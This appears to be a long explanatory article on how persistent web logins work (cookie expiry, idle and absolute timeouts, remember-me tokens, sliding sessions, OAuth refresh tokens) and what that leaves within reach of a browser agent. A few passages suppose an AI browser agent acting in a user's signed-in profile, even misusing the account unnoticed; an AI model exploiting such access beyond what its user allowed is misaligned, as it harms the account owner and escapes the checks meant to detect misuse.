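# Persistent logins: how long web sessions stay valid, and what that leaves open to an AI agent in the browser

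## How a website keeps someone logged in

A persistent login lets a website keep recognising a returning visitor for days, months or years after that person last typed a password. Most sites with user accounts offer some form of it. A bank may log customers out after a few minutes of inactivity, while an email provider or a social network may accept the same browser for a year or more. Site owners chose these periods for the convenience of human users. AI companies now offer browser agents, which read pages, click, type and navigate on a user's behalf. An agent working in a browser where its user is signed in can act on every site that still accepts that browser, so the length of a login now also affects what an agent can reach.

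HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, doesn't connect one request to the next. To keep someone logged in, a site therefore has to have the browser send proof of the login with each request. That proof is nearly always a cookie, a short piece of text that the server gives the browser and the browser sends back.

### From the password form to the next request

Suppose someone fills in a login form and presses the button. The browser sends the username and password to the server, which checks them. If they match, the server creates a record with the account's name and the time of login, and files it under a long random string. It then sends back the first page together with an instruction to store that string. Bingler, West and Wilander (2025), in *Cookies*, the draft revision of the technical standard for cookies, give an example of such an instruction:

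`Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly`

`SID` is the cookie's name, and the characters after the equals sign are the random string. The remaining attributes control how the browser may use the cookie. `Path=/` makes it valid for every page on that host, `Secure` restricts it to encrypted connections, and `HttpOnly` hides it from scripts running in the page.

When the person clicks a link on the site, the browser adds one line to the new request, `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The server looks up the record under that string, finds the account and answers as it would answer its owner. The password plays no further part. A cookie that works this way is an authentication cookie, and the period during which the site accepts requests from the browser as coming from the logged-in user is a session. (Some sites write the session information into the cookie itself and look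 nothing up. The server still has to check what comes back before it trusts it.)

The server has only checked a string, which gives it no new information about the person. Bingler and colleagues point out that encrypting and signing a cookie's contents does not stop an attacker from moving the cookie to another browser or replaying it later. They also describe cookies as "ambient authority" because the browser attaches them to a request based on where the request is going, even when another party caused it. Browsers withhold certain cookies from requests triggered by another site if the site that set the cookies has asked for that. But a click by the user and a click by an agent in the same browser window produce the same `Cookie` line.

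### Session-only and persistent cookies

A server can give a cookie an end date in two ways. The `Expires` attribute names a date and time, and `Max-Age` gives a number of seconds from now; if both are present, `Max-Age` wins. A cookie with either one is a persistent cookie, which the browser keeps on disk when it closes. A cookie with neither is a session-only cookie, and the browser should delete it when it closes. (Many writers call these "session cookies", a confusing name, since a persistent cookie can carry a session too.)

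The difference between session-only cookies and cookies with an end date is not firm. Under the draft standard by Bingler and colleagues, a browser must remove session-only cookies once "the current session is over", but each browser defines when that is. Some browsers reopen the previous tabs after a restart and restore their session-only cookies, so the person is still logged in. The storage rules set a session-only cookie's expiry to the latest date the browser can represent, and a separate flag marks the cookie for removal. If the browser never removes it, nothing in the browser limits its age. A site that leaves out the end date to keep logins short may therefore leave users who always restore their tabs logged in for a very long time.

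A browser profile is the stored state of one browser user. It holds cookies, data that sites have saved through their scripts, and any passwords the user has let the browser remember. For each cookie, the browser stores the name, value, expiry date, host, path, times of creation and last use, and several flags, including `Secure` and `HttpOnly`. It does not record whether the site would still accept the cookie. A list of unexpired cookies is therefore only a rough guide to which sessions are live, meaning that the site would still accept them without a new login.

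### Two clocks

The list is a rough guide because the browser and the server track time separately. The browser stores the cookie's expiry date, while the server keeps its own record of when the session started, when the user was last active and how long the site allows. The two may not agree. The browser returns only the cookie's name and value, so, as Bingler and colleagues note, the server cannot tell from the `Cookie` line alone when the cookie will expire.

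The server's record determines whether the string in a cookie still opens the account, while the cookie's expiry date only determines when that browser stops sending it. If the cookie has eleven months left but the server has deleted its record, the browser still sends the string, the server finds no match, and the person gets the login form. If the cookie has expired but the server's record is still valid, the person also gets the login form, because the browser has deleted the cookie. The session is still open on the server, however, so a copy of the string in another browser would still open the account.

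Logging out can involve both the browser's cookie and the server's record of the session. The server removes the cookie by sending it again with an expiry date in the past, which causes that one browser to delete it. To end the session itself, the site must also delete or cancel its own record. This is called revocation, meaning that the server ends a session before it would have expired. Sites may also revoke sessions for other reasons, such as when a user changes a password or asks to sign out on all devices.

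A site also cannot count on the browser to keep a cookie for its full term. Users clear their cookies, and browsers discard some when storage fills up. Under the draft standard, general-purpose browsers should have room for at least 50 cookies per domain and 3,000 in total. The browser also uses its device's clock to decide when a cookie expires, and that clock may be wrong. Bingler and colleagues therefore forbid servers to rely on a cookie disappearing at exactly the stated time.

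### Idle and absolute timeouts

On the server's side there are commonly two limits. The idle timeout is the longest gap between requests that a session survives. The absolute timeout is the longest time a session lasts after login, however active the user is. A site can apply both, either or neither. Together with the cookie's date and revocation they give a simple rule, in which a session ends, for the browser that holds it, at the earliest of four moments:

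*end = min(last activity + idle timeout, login + absolute timeout, cookie expiry, revocation)*

A limit that the site does not apply drops out of the list.

An invented site has an idle timeout of 30 days, an absolute timeout of 180 days, and a cookie that expires 365 days after login. If someone logs in on 1 March 2026, the absolute limit falls on 28 August 2026 and the cookie expires on 1 March 2027. The session ends by the August date at the latest, or earlier if, for example, the person doesn't use the site for 30 days.

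| What happens after login on 1 March 2026 | Limit that applies first | Session ends |
|---|---|---|
| The user last visits on 20 March | Idle timeout, 30 days after that visit | 19 April 2026 |
| The user visits every week | Absolute timeout, 180 days after login | 28 August 2026 |
| The user visits every week, then changes the password on 5 May, and the site cancels old sessions | Revocation | 5 May 2026 |
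| The user visits every week, but the site set a 60-day cookie and never renews it | Cookie expiry | 30 April 2026, in this browser |

In the first three rows, the session ended at least six months before the cookie was due to expire, so anyone who relied on the expiry date in the browser's settings would have overestimated the login by that much. In the last row, the server's record can outlast the cookie. If the user's final visit was on 28 April, the record stays valid until 28 May, four weeks after the browser has deleted the cookie.

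The rule covers a single session, but some sites also place a remember-me token in the browser. This token is a long-lived secret, stored in a persistent cookie, that starts a new session without a password after the old one ends. To the user, the two sessions look like one continuous login.

### The 400-day cap

Of the four moments, only the cookie's expiry is subject to a limit from outside the site. Chrome used to accept expiry dates thousands of years away. Since version 104, in August 2022, it has shortened any lifetime over 400 days to 400 days, according to Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site. For example, a cookie set on 1 January 2023 with a requested expiry of 1 January 2025 expires on 5 February 2024. The cap doesn't affect session-only cookies, which have no expiry date.

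Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, chose the 400-day limit so that sites people visit about once a year, such as to choose health insurance benefits, would keep working. Thirteen months allows for a visit that comes a little late, and 400 days is a round number close to that. Chivukula (2022), in *Request for position*, asked the developers of Safari's browser engine for their view. John Wilander of Apple supported the limit but observed that it does not cover every annual task, since someone who files taxes early one year and late the next can leave a gap of about 440 days.

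Chromium had also measured how many cookies the cap would affect. About 20% of all cookies that sites set in Chrome had a requested lifetime of more than 400 days. Half of those were set to last two years, and a quarter, or about 5% of all cookies, were set to last ten years or more. These figures cover cookies of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with logins.

The same caution applies to the cookie lifetimes that sites choose under the cap. HTTP Archive's *Cookies*, a survey of the million most popular sites in July 2025, found that only 19% of first-party cookies, those set by the visited site itself, were session-only. On desktop pages, first-party cookies had a median lifetime of 365 days, and at least a tenth had the 400-day maximum. Many of the most common were for analytics and advertising. Bingler and colleagues suggest that a typical session identifier "might reasonably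 be set to expire in two weeks".

Browsers apply the cap differently. Firefox first applied it only to `Expires` dates, and baku, in *Reduce to 400-days the max-age attribute value*, extended it to `Max-Age` in version 140. In August 2023, according to Chivukula (2023), in *Intent to Prototype & Ship*, Safari limited cookies set by a page's scripts to seven days but put no limit on cookies set by the server. Login cookies usually come from the server, as a developer of WebKit, Safari's engine, explained to a user who complained about the seven-day limit, so that limit rarely affects them. Brave may be stricter than all of these, but the evidence is a single test from early 2023. In *Cookie Max-Age too short*, a thread on Brave's forum, one user reported that the browser had cut a twelve-month login cookie to six months.

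The cap is also part of the draft standard, in a weaker form than first proposed. Under the 2022 wording, the limit "MUST NOT" exceed 400 days. Wilander, who is also one of the draft's editors, had asked for something softer, because some programs that exchange cookies are not browsers and may have good reason to keep them longer. The later text requires browsers to have some limit, recommends 400 days and says that it "SHOULD NOT" be higher, which in internet standards allows justified exceptions. Bingler (2025) said that the consequences are mild if a browser ignores the advice, since cookies just stay in storage for longer. Nobody designed the cap as a security limit on logins, and one motive for it, according to Bingler, was to reduce the number of stale cookies.

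The revision is meant to replace RFC 6265, a standard from 2011. The steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards, approved the revision as a Proposed Standard on 2 December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025). It had not yet been published in July 2026, when the minutes of the HTTP Working Group listed it as in final review. Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) are already drafting its successor in *Cookies*.

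### Why the cap does not end a login after 400 days

The 400 days run from the moment the site sets the cookie, and the site can set it again whenever the user comes back. The new cookie replaces the old one of the same name and gets another 400 days. Chrome for Developers recommends setting the cookie again to anyone who wants it to last longer.

In 2023, Chivukula proposed applying Chrome's 400-day cap to cookies stored before the cap existed, and gave an example. A user's browser holds an old cookie that expires in the year 9999. When the user first starts the new version of Chrome on 1 January 2024, Chrome moves the expiry to 4 February 2025. The user visits the site on 1 January 2025, and the site sets the cookie again, which moves the expiry to 5 February 2026. If the site does this at every visit, one visit a year keeps the cookie from expiring.

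Chrome's figures suggest that few page loads depend on cookies that sites don't renew for that long. Chivukula reported that fewer than 0.035% of page loads in September 2023 sent a cookie that had gone 350 to 400 days without renewal. Because the figure counts page loads, it gives little weight to sites that people open once a year, where they would notice the cap.

If a site renews its cookie at each visit, the browser's 400-day limit restarts each time, so it caps the time between visits but not the total length of the login. Someone who opens their email every morning never comes near the limit. If the site also has no absolute timeout and never revokes the session, the same login can last for as long as the person keeps using that browser profile.

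## The remember-me token: Miller's and Jaspan's designs

A site could keep people logged in for months by letting its ordinary sessions last that long. The browser would then send the same valid string with every request for months. A thief who copied it could use it until the session ended, probably without the site or the account's owner noticing. *persistent logins in elixir with expected*, an article about a login package for the programming language Elixir, gives this risk as the reason not to make sessions permanent.

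A remember-me token avoids the problem by supplementing a short session. The session can last perhaps half an hour, while the token lasts for weeks or months. The server uses the token only when the browser sends a request without a live session. This happens fairly rarely, so replacing the token after every use is practical.

### Miller's single-use token

Early remember-me features were often cruder. AppFuse, an open-source Java web application, stored the username and password in cookies, according to Raible Designs' *AppFuse Refactorings Part III* (2004). PHP Architect's *Persistent Logins* (2005) called this the most common mistake its author found when auditing such features. Anyone who steals such a cookie learns the password, which works until the owner changes it.

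In January 2004 Charles Miller published an alternative under the title "Persistent Login Cookie Best Practice". Matt Raible, AppFuse's developer, read it that month and, as Raible (2004), in *How blogging has helped me this morning*, put it, the site needs a table with two columns, one for the username and one for a random 128-bit number that changes at every login. The full procedure runs as follows:

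1. The user logs in with a password and ticks "Remember me". The server generates a random token, stores it beside the username, and sends both to the browser in a persistent cookie. The session has its own, separate cookie.
2. The session ends. On the next visit the browser has only the remember-me cookie to offer, and the server looks for that username and token in its table.
3. If the pair is there, the server starts a new session, deletes the used token, and issues a fresh one in a new cookie.
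4. If the pair is missing, the server ignores the cookie and shows the login form.

Each browser gets its own row, so a user can stay logged in on a laptop and a phone at once. Miller also let users erase all their remembered logins in one step. In its version, PHP Architect set the cookie to expire after a week and suggested keeping the real expiry date on the server.

The scheme shortens the life of each token but does little against a quick thief. If the thief uses a stolen token before its owner does, the server gives the replacement to the thief. The owner's cookie no longer matches anything, so the owner sees a login form, assumes something broke, and logs in again. The thief's login stays valid in its own row.

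### Remembered and fully authenticated users

Miller's second safeguard limits the damage even when nobody notices a theft. The server distinguishes a remembered user, whom it recognises only by the cookie, from a fully authenticated one, who has typed the password in the current session. In Barry Jaspan's summary of the scheme, a remembered user must log in through the ordinary form before changing the password, viewing personally identifying information or spending money.

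Raible built part of this into AppFuse. When a cookie started the session, the program set a flag, hid the password field on the user's profile page, and told the user to log out and in again to change the password. PHP Architect went further in one respect and recommended asking for the password immediately before any important transaction. Under Miller's rule, someone who typed the password ten minutes ago can buy something without entering it again, and so can anyone else who uses that browser before the session ends.

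The protection this distinction gives depends on what the site bars remembered visitors from doing. Miller's ban on viewing personal information would suit a shop, where a remembered visitor can still browse the catalogue and fill a basket. An email provider could hardly apply it, because nearly everything in an inbox is personal information and people tick "remember me" to read their mail.

The line also assumes that whoever holds the cookie does not have the password. A password prompt is a weak barrier in a browser that has saved the password and can fill it in. In *Remember Me?*, Moseley (2007) asked whether the checkbox was still worth having now that browsers could fill in login forms. He reasoned that if a site sends its cookies only over encrypted connections, a thief who steals them could probably steal the browser's saved form data as well.

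### Jaspan's series identifier

Moseley's December 2007 post already linked to Jaspan's "Improved Persistent Login Cookie Best Practice", which set out to make theft visible. Jaspan pointed out that if a site treated every invalid remember-me cookie as a sign of theft, cancelling all the user's remembered logins and showing a warning, anyone could log out anyone else. Usernames are easy to guess, so an attacker could send a made-up cookie for every account on the site and end every remembered login.

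His solution was a third value. Besides the username and token, the cookie carries a series identifier, another long random number, which the server generates when the user logs in with a password. The token changes at each use, but the series stays the same for as long as that remembered login lasts. When a browser presents the cookie, the server has three cases to deal with:

| Username and series | Token | What the server does |
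|---|---|---|
| In the table | Matches | Starts a session, replaces the token, keeps the series |
| In the table | Differs | Assumes theft, deletes all of the user's remembered logins, shows a strong warning |
| Not in the table | Not checked | Ignores the cookie and shows the login form |

The middle row does the new work. Nobody can realistically guess a series identifier, so a browser that presents a real series with the wrong token must have held the right token at some earlier time. If the token has moved on since then, somebody else has used it. Two parties therefore had the same cookie, and one of them copied it. (Refresh-token rotation in OAuth, a standard for giving apps access to accounts, rests on the same reasoning.)

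The series must stay constant for this to work. If the server generated a new series at each use, it could not tell an old stolen cookie from one that had expired and been deleted from the table.

### A theft, hour by hour

Suppose Anna uses a site whose sessions last at most 30 minutes, after which her browser relies on its remember-me token. Her series is `7c2e`, and her first token is `a41b`. (Real values are far longer.) On Monday morning she logs in, reads a few pages and leaves. That evening, malware on her laptop copies the remember-me cookie.

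| Time | Event | Token stored on the server afterwards | Who holds that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Anna logs in with her password and ticks the box | `a41b` | Anna |
| Monday, 21:00 | Malware copies the cookie | `a41b` | Anna and the thief |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | The thief presents `7c2e` and `a41b`; both match | `d09f` | The thief |
| Tuesday, 08:30 | Anna returns with `7c2e` and `a41b`; the series matches, the token differs | None, all her logins deleted | Nobody |
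| Tuesday, 08:45 | The thief presents `7c2e` and `d09f`; the series is unknown | None | Nobody |

The thief had access to the account for six and a half hours. Under Miller's scheme, Anna would have seen a plain login form at 08:30, and the thief could have come back at 08:45 and on later days until the remembered login expired.

If Anna returns before the thief does, the thief is refused but sees the warning meant for her. Say she visits on Monday at 22:00, presents `a41b` and receives `d09f`. When the thief tries `a41b` at 02:00, the series is known but the token is outdated, so the server refuses the login. The mismatch proves that two parties have held the cookie but doesn't show which of them is Anna, so the warning appears on the thief's screen. The server also deletes Anna's logins, and on Tuesday morning she finds a login form and no explanation, unless the site has also emailed her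 or saved the warning for her next login.

Deleting the remembered logins doesn't automatically end a session the thief has already started, because the session has its own cookie and record. A thief who opened one at 08:20 on Tuesday could keep using it until 08:50, twenty minutes after the alarm. Jaspan advised sites to give that session a session-only cookie and to enforce a fairly short maximum lifetime on the server. The Elixir package stores the session's identifier with each remembered login, so deleting the login ends the session at once. It also lets developers show users a list of their logins and let them end each one separately.

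Short sessions also help detect theft, because the server checks the remember-me token only after Anna's session has ended. If a site keeps her session alive through gaps of up to 30 days between visits, the server might not check her token for months, and the thief could keep renewing the stolen login undetected.

### Hashed and split tokens

In Jaspan's design, the server stores working credentials in a table, so anyone who gets a copy of the table can build a valid cookie for every remembered user. Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2015), a security consultancy, therefore recommended storing only a SHA-256 hash of the secret. A hash function turns the secret into a fixed-length string, and nobody can practically recover the secret from that string. When a browser presents its cookie, the server hashes the secret inside and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who reads the table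 gets only the hashes, which can't be used to build a valid cookie.

Sites usually hash passwords with deliberately slow functions, because people choose guessable passwords and an attacker with a stolen table can try millions of candidates. A token with 128 random bits doesn't need a slow hash, because guessing it would take about five billion billion years on average, even at a trillion guesses a second. *Remember Me Safely* (Resonant Core, 2015) originally used PHP's slow password functions for its tokens, but dropped them after two security researchers commented on the article.

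The arithmetic holds only if the token is random. Paragon Initiative Enterprises warned against PHP's ordinary generator, `mt_rand`, whose output isn't meant for security, and recommended `random_bytes`. PHP Architect's 2005 sample built its token from `rand`, which is no more secure than `mt_rand`.

A second refinement addresses a subtler timing leak. If the server searches its table for the whole secret, the database compares strings, and a comparison that fails at the first character finishes slightly sooner than one that fails at the last. An attacker who measured those differences could in principle work out a valid token piece by piece. Paragon Initiative Enterprises conceded that the differences are measured in nanoseconds and the attack is hard to carry out, but saw no reason for a login library to take the risk.

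Their solution splits the cookie into a selector and a validator. The selector is a random value that only identifies the row. The server looks it up in the normal way, which may leak timing information about the selector, but the selector alone can't log anyone in. The server then hashes the validator and compares the result with the stored hash, using a function that takes the same time wherever the strings differ.

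The selector resembles Jaspan's series, since both identify a row while another value proves the right to use it. But neither of the 2015 designs detects theft. The login steps that Paragon Initiative Enterprises listed don't replace the validator, so a stolen cookie works until it expires or the site cancels it, though the company did advise cancelling all of a user's tokens when the password changes. Resonant Core's code does replace the token each time the cookie logs someone in, and gives the new one another 14 days, but it deletes the old row and creates one with a new selector. An outdated cookie then matches nothing, and the server just logs it as invalid, which is the outcome Jaspan had warned about. The printed code also has its date test reversed, so it looks up only tokens that have already expired.

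A site can combine the two approaches by keeping the selector constant as the series, replacing the validator at each use, and storing only the validator's hash. Because the table contains the selectors, an attacker with a leaked copy could then set off false theft alarms, but could not log in.

### False alarms and missed thefts

Single-use tokens work reliably only when requests arrive one at a time, but browsers often send several at once. If Anna reopens her browser and it restores two tabs from the same site, both may send `a41b` within milliseconds of each other. The server accepts the first request and replaces the token. The second request then arrives with a known series and an outdated token, which Jaspan's design treats as theft, and Anna loses all her remembered logins. The same can happen if the connection drops after the server replaces the token but before the new one reaches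 her browser, because the browser will send the old token next time.

A site can reduce this problem by accepting the previous token for a few seconds after replacing it. A thief could also use the old token during those seconds, but the risk seems acceptable because users will learn to ignore a warning that appears too often without cause. The problem would be much worse with ordinary session cookies, which every open tab sends with every request. This is one reason to apply the check only to the remember-me token.

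The opposite failure is a theft that never causes a mismatch. The site detects a theft only when the victim's browser presents the old token after the thief has used it. That never happens if Anna has stopped using the site. It also never happens if she has cleared her cookies or replaced her laptop, even if she visits every day, because logging in again starts a new series and leaves the thief's series valid. The thief then keeps access until the remembered login expires or until Anna or the site ends all her logins. If the site restarts the expiry period with each new token, the login may never expire.

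### Spring Security's two versions

Developers rarely write this code themselves. Spring Security, which handles logins for Java web applications, supplies two versions, and Spring's *Remember-Me Authentication* documents both. The two versions differ a good deal in what a site can do about a stolen cookie.

The simpler one stores nothing on the server for each login. The cookie contains the username, an expiry time, the name of a hash algorithm and a signature:

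`signature = hash(username : expiry time : password : key)`

The server has the user's stored password and a private key, so it can recompute the signature and check that nobody has altered the cookie. The expiry date is set at login, and the server can't cancel the cookie in one browser without cancelling the user's cookies in other browsers too. Changing the password invalidates all of that user's cookies, and changing the key invalidates every user's. Spring acknowledges that a captured cookie works from any browser until it expires or the password or key changes. The server doesn't replace the cookie at each use, so a theft leaves no sign. Spring advises sites that need more security to use the other version or leave remember-me off.

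The second version follows Jaspan. Its table, `persistent_logins`, has columns for the username, series, token and time of last use, and is keyed by series. Spring leaves the username out of the cookie to avoid revealing a valid login name, and the cookie doesn't need it because the series already identifies the row. The table has no column for the date of the original login, so a developer who wants remembered logins to end after, say, 90 days regardless of use would have to record that date somewhere else.

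Spring also lets an application distinguish the two kinds of user. When a cookie starts the session, Spring represents the login with a separate type of object, `RememberMeAuthenticationToken`, and the application can check for that type before it allows a payment or a new password. The developer has to add this check. The sample configuration in Spring's documentation requires only that users be authenticated on every page, and remembered users meet that condition. A site that copied it unchanged would have long logins without Miller's limits.

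### The token in its own browser

In *Preventing token theft*, Garrett writes of any site that relies on such tokens, "As far as the site is concerned, anyone with your token is you." Jaspan's check improves on this only where a second copy of the token exists, because it relies on the two copies no longer matching once both are in use.

The browser that received the token holds a single copy of it. Each time a session ends, the browser presents the current token, the server matches it and sends a new one, and the browser stores the replacement. The exchange is the same whether Anna is at the keyboard, a colleague is using her unlocked laptop, or a browser agent opens the site in her profile at three in the morning. Hardware-bound keys, which make a copied login useless on another device, don't change this.

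If the agent instead worked from a copy of Anna's profile, her browser and the agent's would each hold `a41b`, and whichever presented it second would trigger the theft warning and log out both. Jaspan's design would thus flag an agent that Anna had set up herself on a second machine, but would not detect one that was misusing her account from the first machine.

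## Sliding expiration and refresh tokens

A site can also keep people logged in without a remember-me token by extending the session. Under sliding expiration, activity moves the session's expiry date forward, restarting the idle timeout. ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, does this by default, and anyone can check the exact rule in its public source code.

### A 14-day cookie in ASP.NET Core

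When someone logs in, ASP.NET Core creates a ticket containing the user's identity, the time of issue and an expiry time, encrypts it, and sends it to the browser in a cookie. By default, the server keeps no copy. The framework's settings file, *CookieAuthenticationOptions.cs*, makes the ticket valid for 14 days and turns on sliding expiration. ASP.NET Core Identity, the framework's built-in account system, also uses 14 days, according to Duende Software's *Session Expiration*, while Duende's own login server defaults to 10 hours.

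The ticket's expiry is separate from the cookie's. The browser gets a session-only cookie unless the developer asks for a persistent one. Anderson, in *Use cookie authentication without ASP.NET Core Identity*, advises making the cookie persistent only if the user has agreed, for example by ticking "Remember Me". In either case, the server checks the expiry date inside the ticket.

A visit extends the session only when more than half of the window has passed. *CookieAuthenticationHandler.cs*, the code that processes each request, then renews the ticket for a full 14 days from that visit. Microsoft's *Roles.CookieSlidingExpiration Property* describes the same halfway rule in an older version of ASP.NET, for cookies that held users' roles.

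Suppose someone logs in on day 0, with a persistent cookie, and visits on days 3, 8 and 20:

| Day | Age of the ticket | Time left | What the server does | Ticket now expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New | 14 days | Issues the ticket | Day 14 |
| 3 | 3 days | 11 days | Accepts it unchanged | Day 14 |
| 8 | 8 days | 6 days | Renews it | Day 22 |
| 20 | 12 days | 2 days | Renews it | Day 34 |

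The visit on day 3 did not change the expiry date. A second visit on day 6 instead of day 8 would not have changed it either, and the person would have found a login form on day 15, after only nine days away. The real idle timeout is therefore between 7 and 14 days, depending on when in the window the last visit fell.

This can log out people who visit every week. Suppose someone logs in on a Monday at 09:00 and visits for two minutes the next Monday at 08:55. The ticket is five minutes short of halfway through its lifetime, so the server doesn't renew it. When they return on the third Monday at 09:05, it has expired.

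### How long a sliding session lasts

Under sliding expiration with no absolute timeout, a session expires only when the user stays away for longer than the idle timeout, so how long it lasts depends on how often the user visits.

Assume that visits come at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of *r* per day, and that every visit restarts an idle window of *T* days. Nothing else ends the session. Let *L* be its expected length, counted from login. The user returns within the window with probability 1 − e^(−rT). If so, the clock restarts and the session has the same expected future as it had at login. If not, the session ends after *T* days. The first stretch, up to the next visit or the end of the window, lasts (1 − e^(−rT))/r days on average, so

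*L = (1 − e^(−rT))/r + (1 − e^(−rT)) × L*

Solving for *L* gives

*L = (e^(rT) − 1)/r*

ASP.NET Core's halfway rule shortens this. Visits in the first half of the window don't count, so the session survives only if at least one visit falls in the second half. The same reasoning then gives

*L = (T/2) × e^(rT/2) + (e^(rT/2) − 1)/r*

With a window of 14 days, the two formulas give these figures:

| Average visits | Chance that a given gap exceeds 14 days | Expected life if every visit renews | Expected life under the halfway rule |
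|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 1 in 7 | 45 days | 31 days |
| Two a week | 1 in 55 | 188 days | 74 days |
| One a day | 1 in 1.2 million | 1.2 million days | 8,772 days |

In the first formula, a session's expected life grows exponentially with *rT*, the average number of visits per window. Going from one visit a week to two makes it four times as long, and with daily visits it is about 3,300 years. Even under the halfway rule, daily visits give an expected life of 24 years.

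Real sessions can differ from these figures. A daily visitor is far more likely to lose a session by going on holiday for two weeks than through a chance run of missed days. People also clear their cookies, replace their laptops and log out. On the other hand, many people check a site more regularly than the model assumes, which makes long gaps rarer. In practice, a two-week idle timeout hardly limits a frequent visitor's session, so something else has to end it.

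If visits are regular, the session need never end. As long as every gap is shorter than seven days, some visit always falls in the second half of the window. The first visit after day 7 must come before day 14, and it renews the ticket for another 14 days. The same then happens in the next window, and so on indefinitely. (A perfectly regular gap of between 7 and 14 days works too, because every visit then falls in the second half.)

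The handler treats any request with a valid ticket as activity, whether or not a person made it. A browser agent that checks the site every morning therefore keeps the session alive, as does an open tab that contacts the server in the background. Developers can exclude such requests. Microsoft's sample program, *Program.cs*, stops certain calls from renewing the cookie, but it also lets other requests renew it after a quarter of the window instead of half.

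### Giving a sliding session an end date

A developer who wants an absolute timeout in ASP.NET Core has to add one, and the documentation is a little misleading about how. Anderson writes that setting `ExpiresUtc` at login, for example to 20 minutes ahead, fixes an absolute expiry that ignores sliding. But the code in *CookieAuthenticationHandler.cs* doesn't check who chose the expiry date. It checks whether sliding expiration is on, whether the ticket has both an issue date and an expiry date, and whether the developer has forbidden renewal through `AllowRefresh`. A 20-minute ticket that the browser sends in its twelfth minute would therefore get another 20 minutes, unless the developer had also set `AllowRefresh` to false or turned sliding off.

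A fixed end date by itself also removes the idle timeout. To have both, a site must keep a separate record of when the login happened, because the handler overwrites the ticket's time of issue at each renewal. Allen (2014), in *sliding and absolute expiration with cookie authentication middleware*, solved this problem in an earlier generation of Microsoft's software. His cookie had a sliding window of one hour. At login he stored a second expiry time in it, ten hours ahead, and his code checked this on every request and rejected the cookie once the time had passed. The same approach should work in the current handler, because it copies a ticket's other properties into each replacement.

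An absolute timeout matters more here because the server keeps no records. Anderson warns that the owner of a disabled account stays signed in for as long as the cookie is valid, and a sliding cookie can stay valid indefinitely. Renewing a ticket also doesn't cancel the old one. In the example above, a thief who copied the cookie on day 5 could use the copy until day 14, and could get a renewed ticket by using it after day 7. Logging out wouldn't help the victim, because it only deletes the cookie in the victim's browser.

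The theft also would not raise an alarm like the one Jaspan designed, because the server accepts both copies. A site can store the tickets on the server, so that logging out ends the session there. It can also check every cookie against the user database, though Anderson cautions that doing this on every request may slow the site considerably.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth uses two credentials to keep an app connected to an account. When a user approves an app, the authorization server, which handles the login, sends the app an access token and often a refresh token. The app attaches the access token to each request for data. When the access token expires, the app sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The user isn't involved and usually doesn't notice.

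Access tokens are short-lived because they can be hard to cancel. A server that holds the user's data can often verify a token without asking the authorization server whether it is still valid. The UK's Ministry of Justice gives this reason in *Token Lifetime Policy* for refusing to extend access tokens beyond one hour. If someone stole a token that lasted eight hours, the ministry could not end that access until the token expired. It tells its developers to use refresh tokens instead, so that staff don't have to log in again every hour.

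The refresh token can last much longer than the access token because it goes only to the authorization server, which can reject it at any time. Its longer life also makes it more valuable to a thief, who could use it to obtain one access token after another.

### Rotation and reuse detection

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set out how to protect refresh tokens in RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025). The strictest rules concern public clients, which are apps that run on the user's device and so can't keep a secret of their own. The authorization server must either bind a public client's refresh token cryptographically to one installation of the app, so that a copied token is useless on its own, or rotate the token, replacing it each time the app uses it.

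Rotation detects theft the same way Jaspan's remember-me design does. The server invalidates the old token but keeps a record of the grant it belonged to, which is the user's original approval of the app. If anyone presents the old token again, the server revokes the current one, so the thief loses access and the real app has to ask for a new grant.

Software that rotates tokens doesn't necessarily cancel the related tokens when an old one is reused. Django OAuth Toolkit, a package for building authorization servers, rotates tokens by default, but its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* tells developers to switch on a separate setting if they want a reused token to cancel every token descended from the same grant. Without that cancellation, a thief who uses the token first can keep the replacement, as in Miller's scheme.

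### Limits on refresh tokens

The original OAuth 2.0 standard, from 2012, sets no binding rule on how long a refresh token may last. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) points out that the standard describes refresh tokens only as "typically long-lasting". RFC 9700 recommends that they expire after a period without use but lets each authorization server decide how long that period is.

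RFC 10017, *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, which the RFC Editor announced on 21 August 2026, tightened the IETF's rules for apps that run as scripts in a web page. The authorization server must set either a maximum lifetime or an idle limit for refresh tokens. If the first refresh token had a fixed expiry date, rotation must not extend it. In the standard's example, an app receives a 10-minute access token and an 8-hour refresh token when the user approves it. Ten minutes later, the app exchanges the refresh token for a new one that lasts 7 hours and 50 minutes. After eight hours, the server refuses any further exchange.

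Because the rule requires only one of the two limits, a server can comply by setting only an idle limit. Its refresh tokens then behave like a purely sliding session, which frequent use can extend indefinitely. Even a server that enforces the 8-hour limit may not ask for a password when that limit is reached. The app has to start the approval procedure again, but RFC 10017 allows it to rely on the user's existing session with the authorization server. In a browser, that session typically depends on a cookie.

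Apps generally can't tell when a refresh token will expire. The authorization server's reply includes a field called `expires_in`, but it gives the lifetime of the access token. According to *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for OAuth developers, the refresh token's expiration date is deliberately omitted because an app could do nothing useful with it. Watson, who works at Google, disagrees because an app that knew the date could ask the user to renew access the next time they were present, before a background task failed.

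His draft would add two numbers to the reply, one for the idle limit and one for the time until the user's approval expires. In his example, the app must exchange its token at least every 7 days, and the user has approved access for 10 days. On day 0 the reply gives 7 and 10 days. On day 2 it gives 7 and 8, and on day 7 both numbers are 3, because the idle limit can't run past the end of the approval. The app's access ends on day 10, however active it is. A server may leave out the second number, which means the approval has no fixed limit.

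### Microsoft Entra ID

Microsoft Entra ID is the login service that many employers use for Microsoft 365 and other work applications. Its access tokens last one hour by default at the Ministry of Justice, but Microsoft documentation from May 2025, reproduced in *What changed on this day* (2025), gives 20 to 28 hours for a long-lived type. Microsoft's *refresh tokens* gives a default refresh-token lifetime of 90 days for most apps and 24 hours for single-page apps, which run as scripts in a web page. Another version of that documentation also lists 24 hours for apps whose users log in with a one-time code sent by email.

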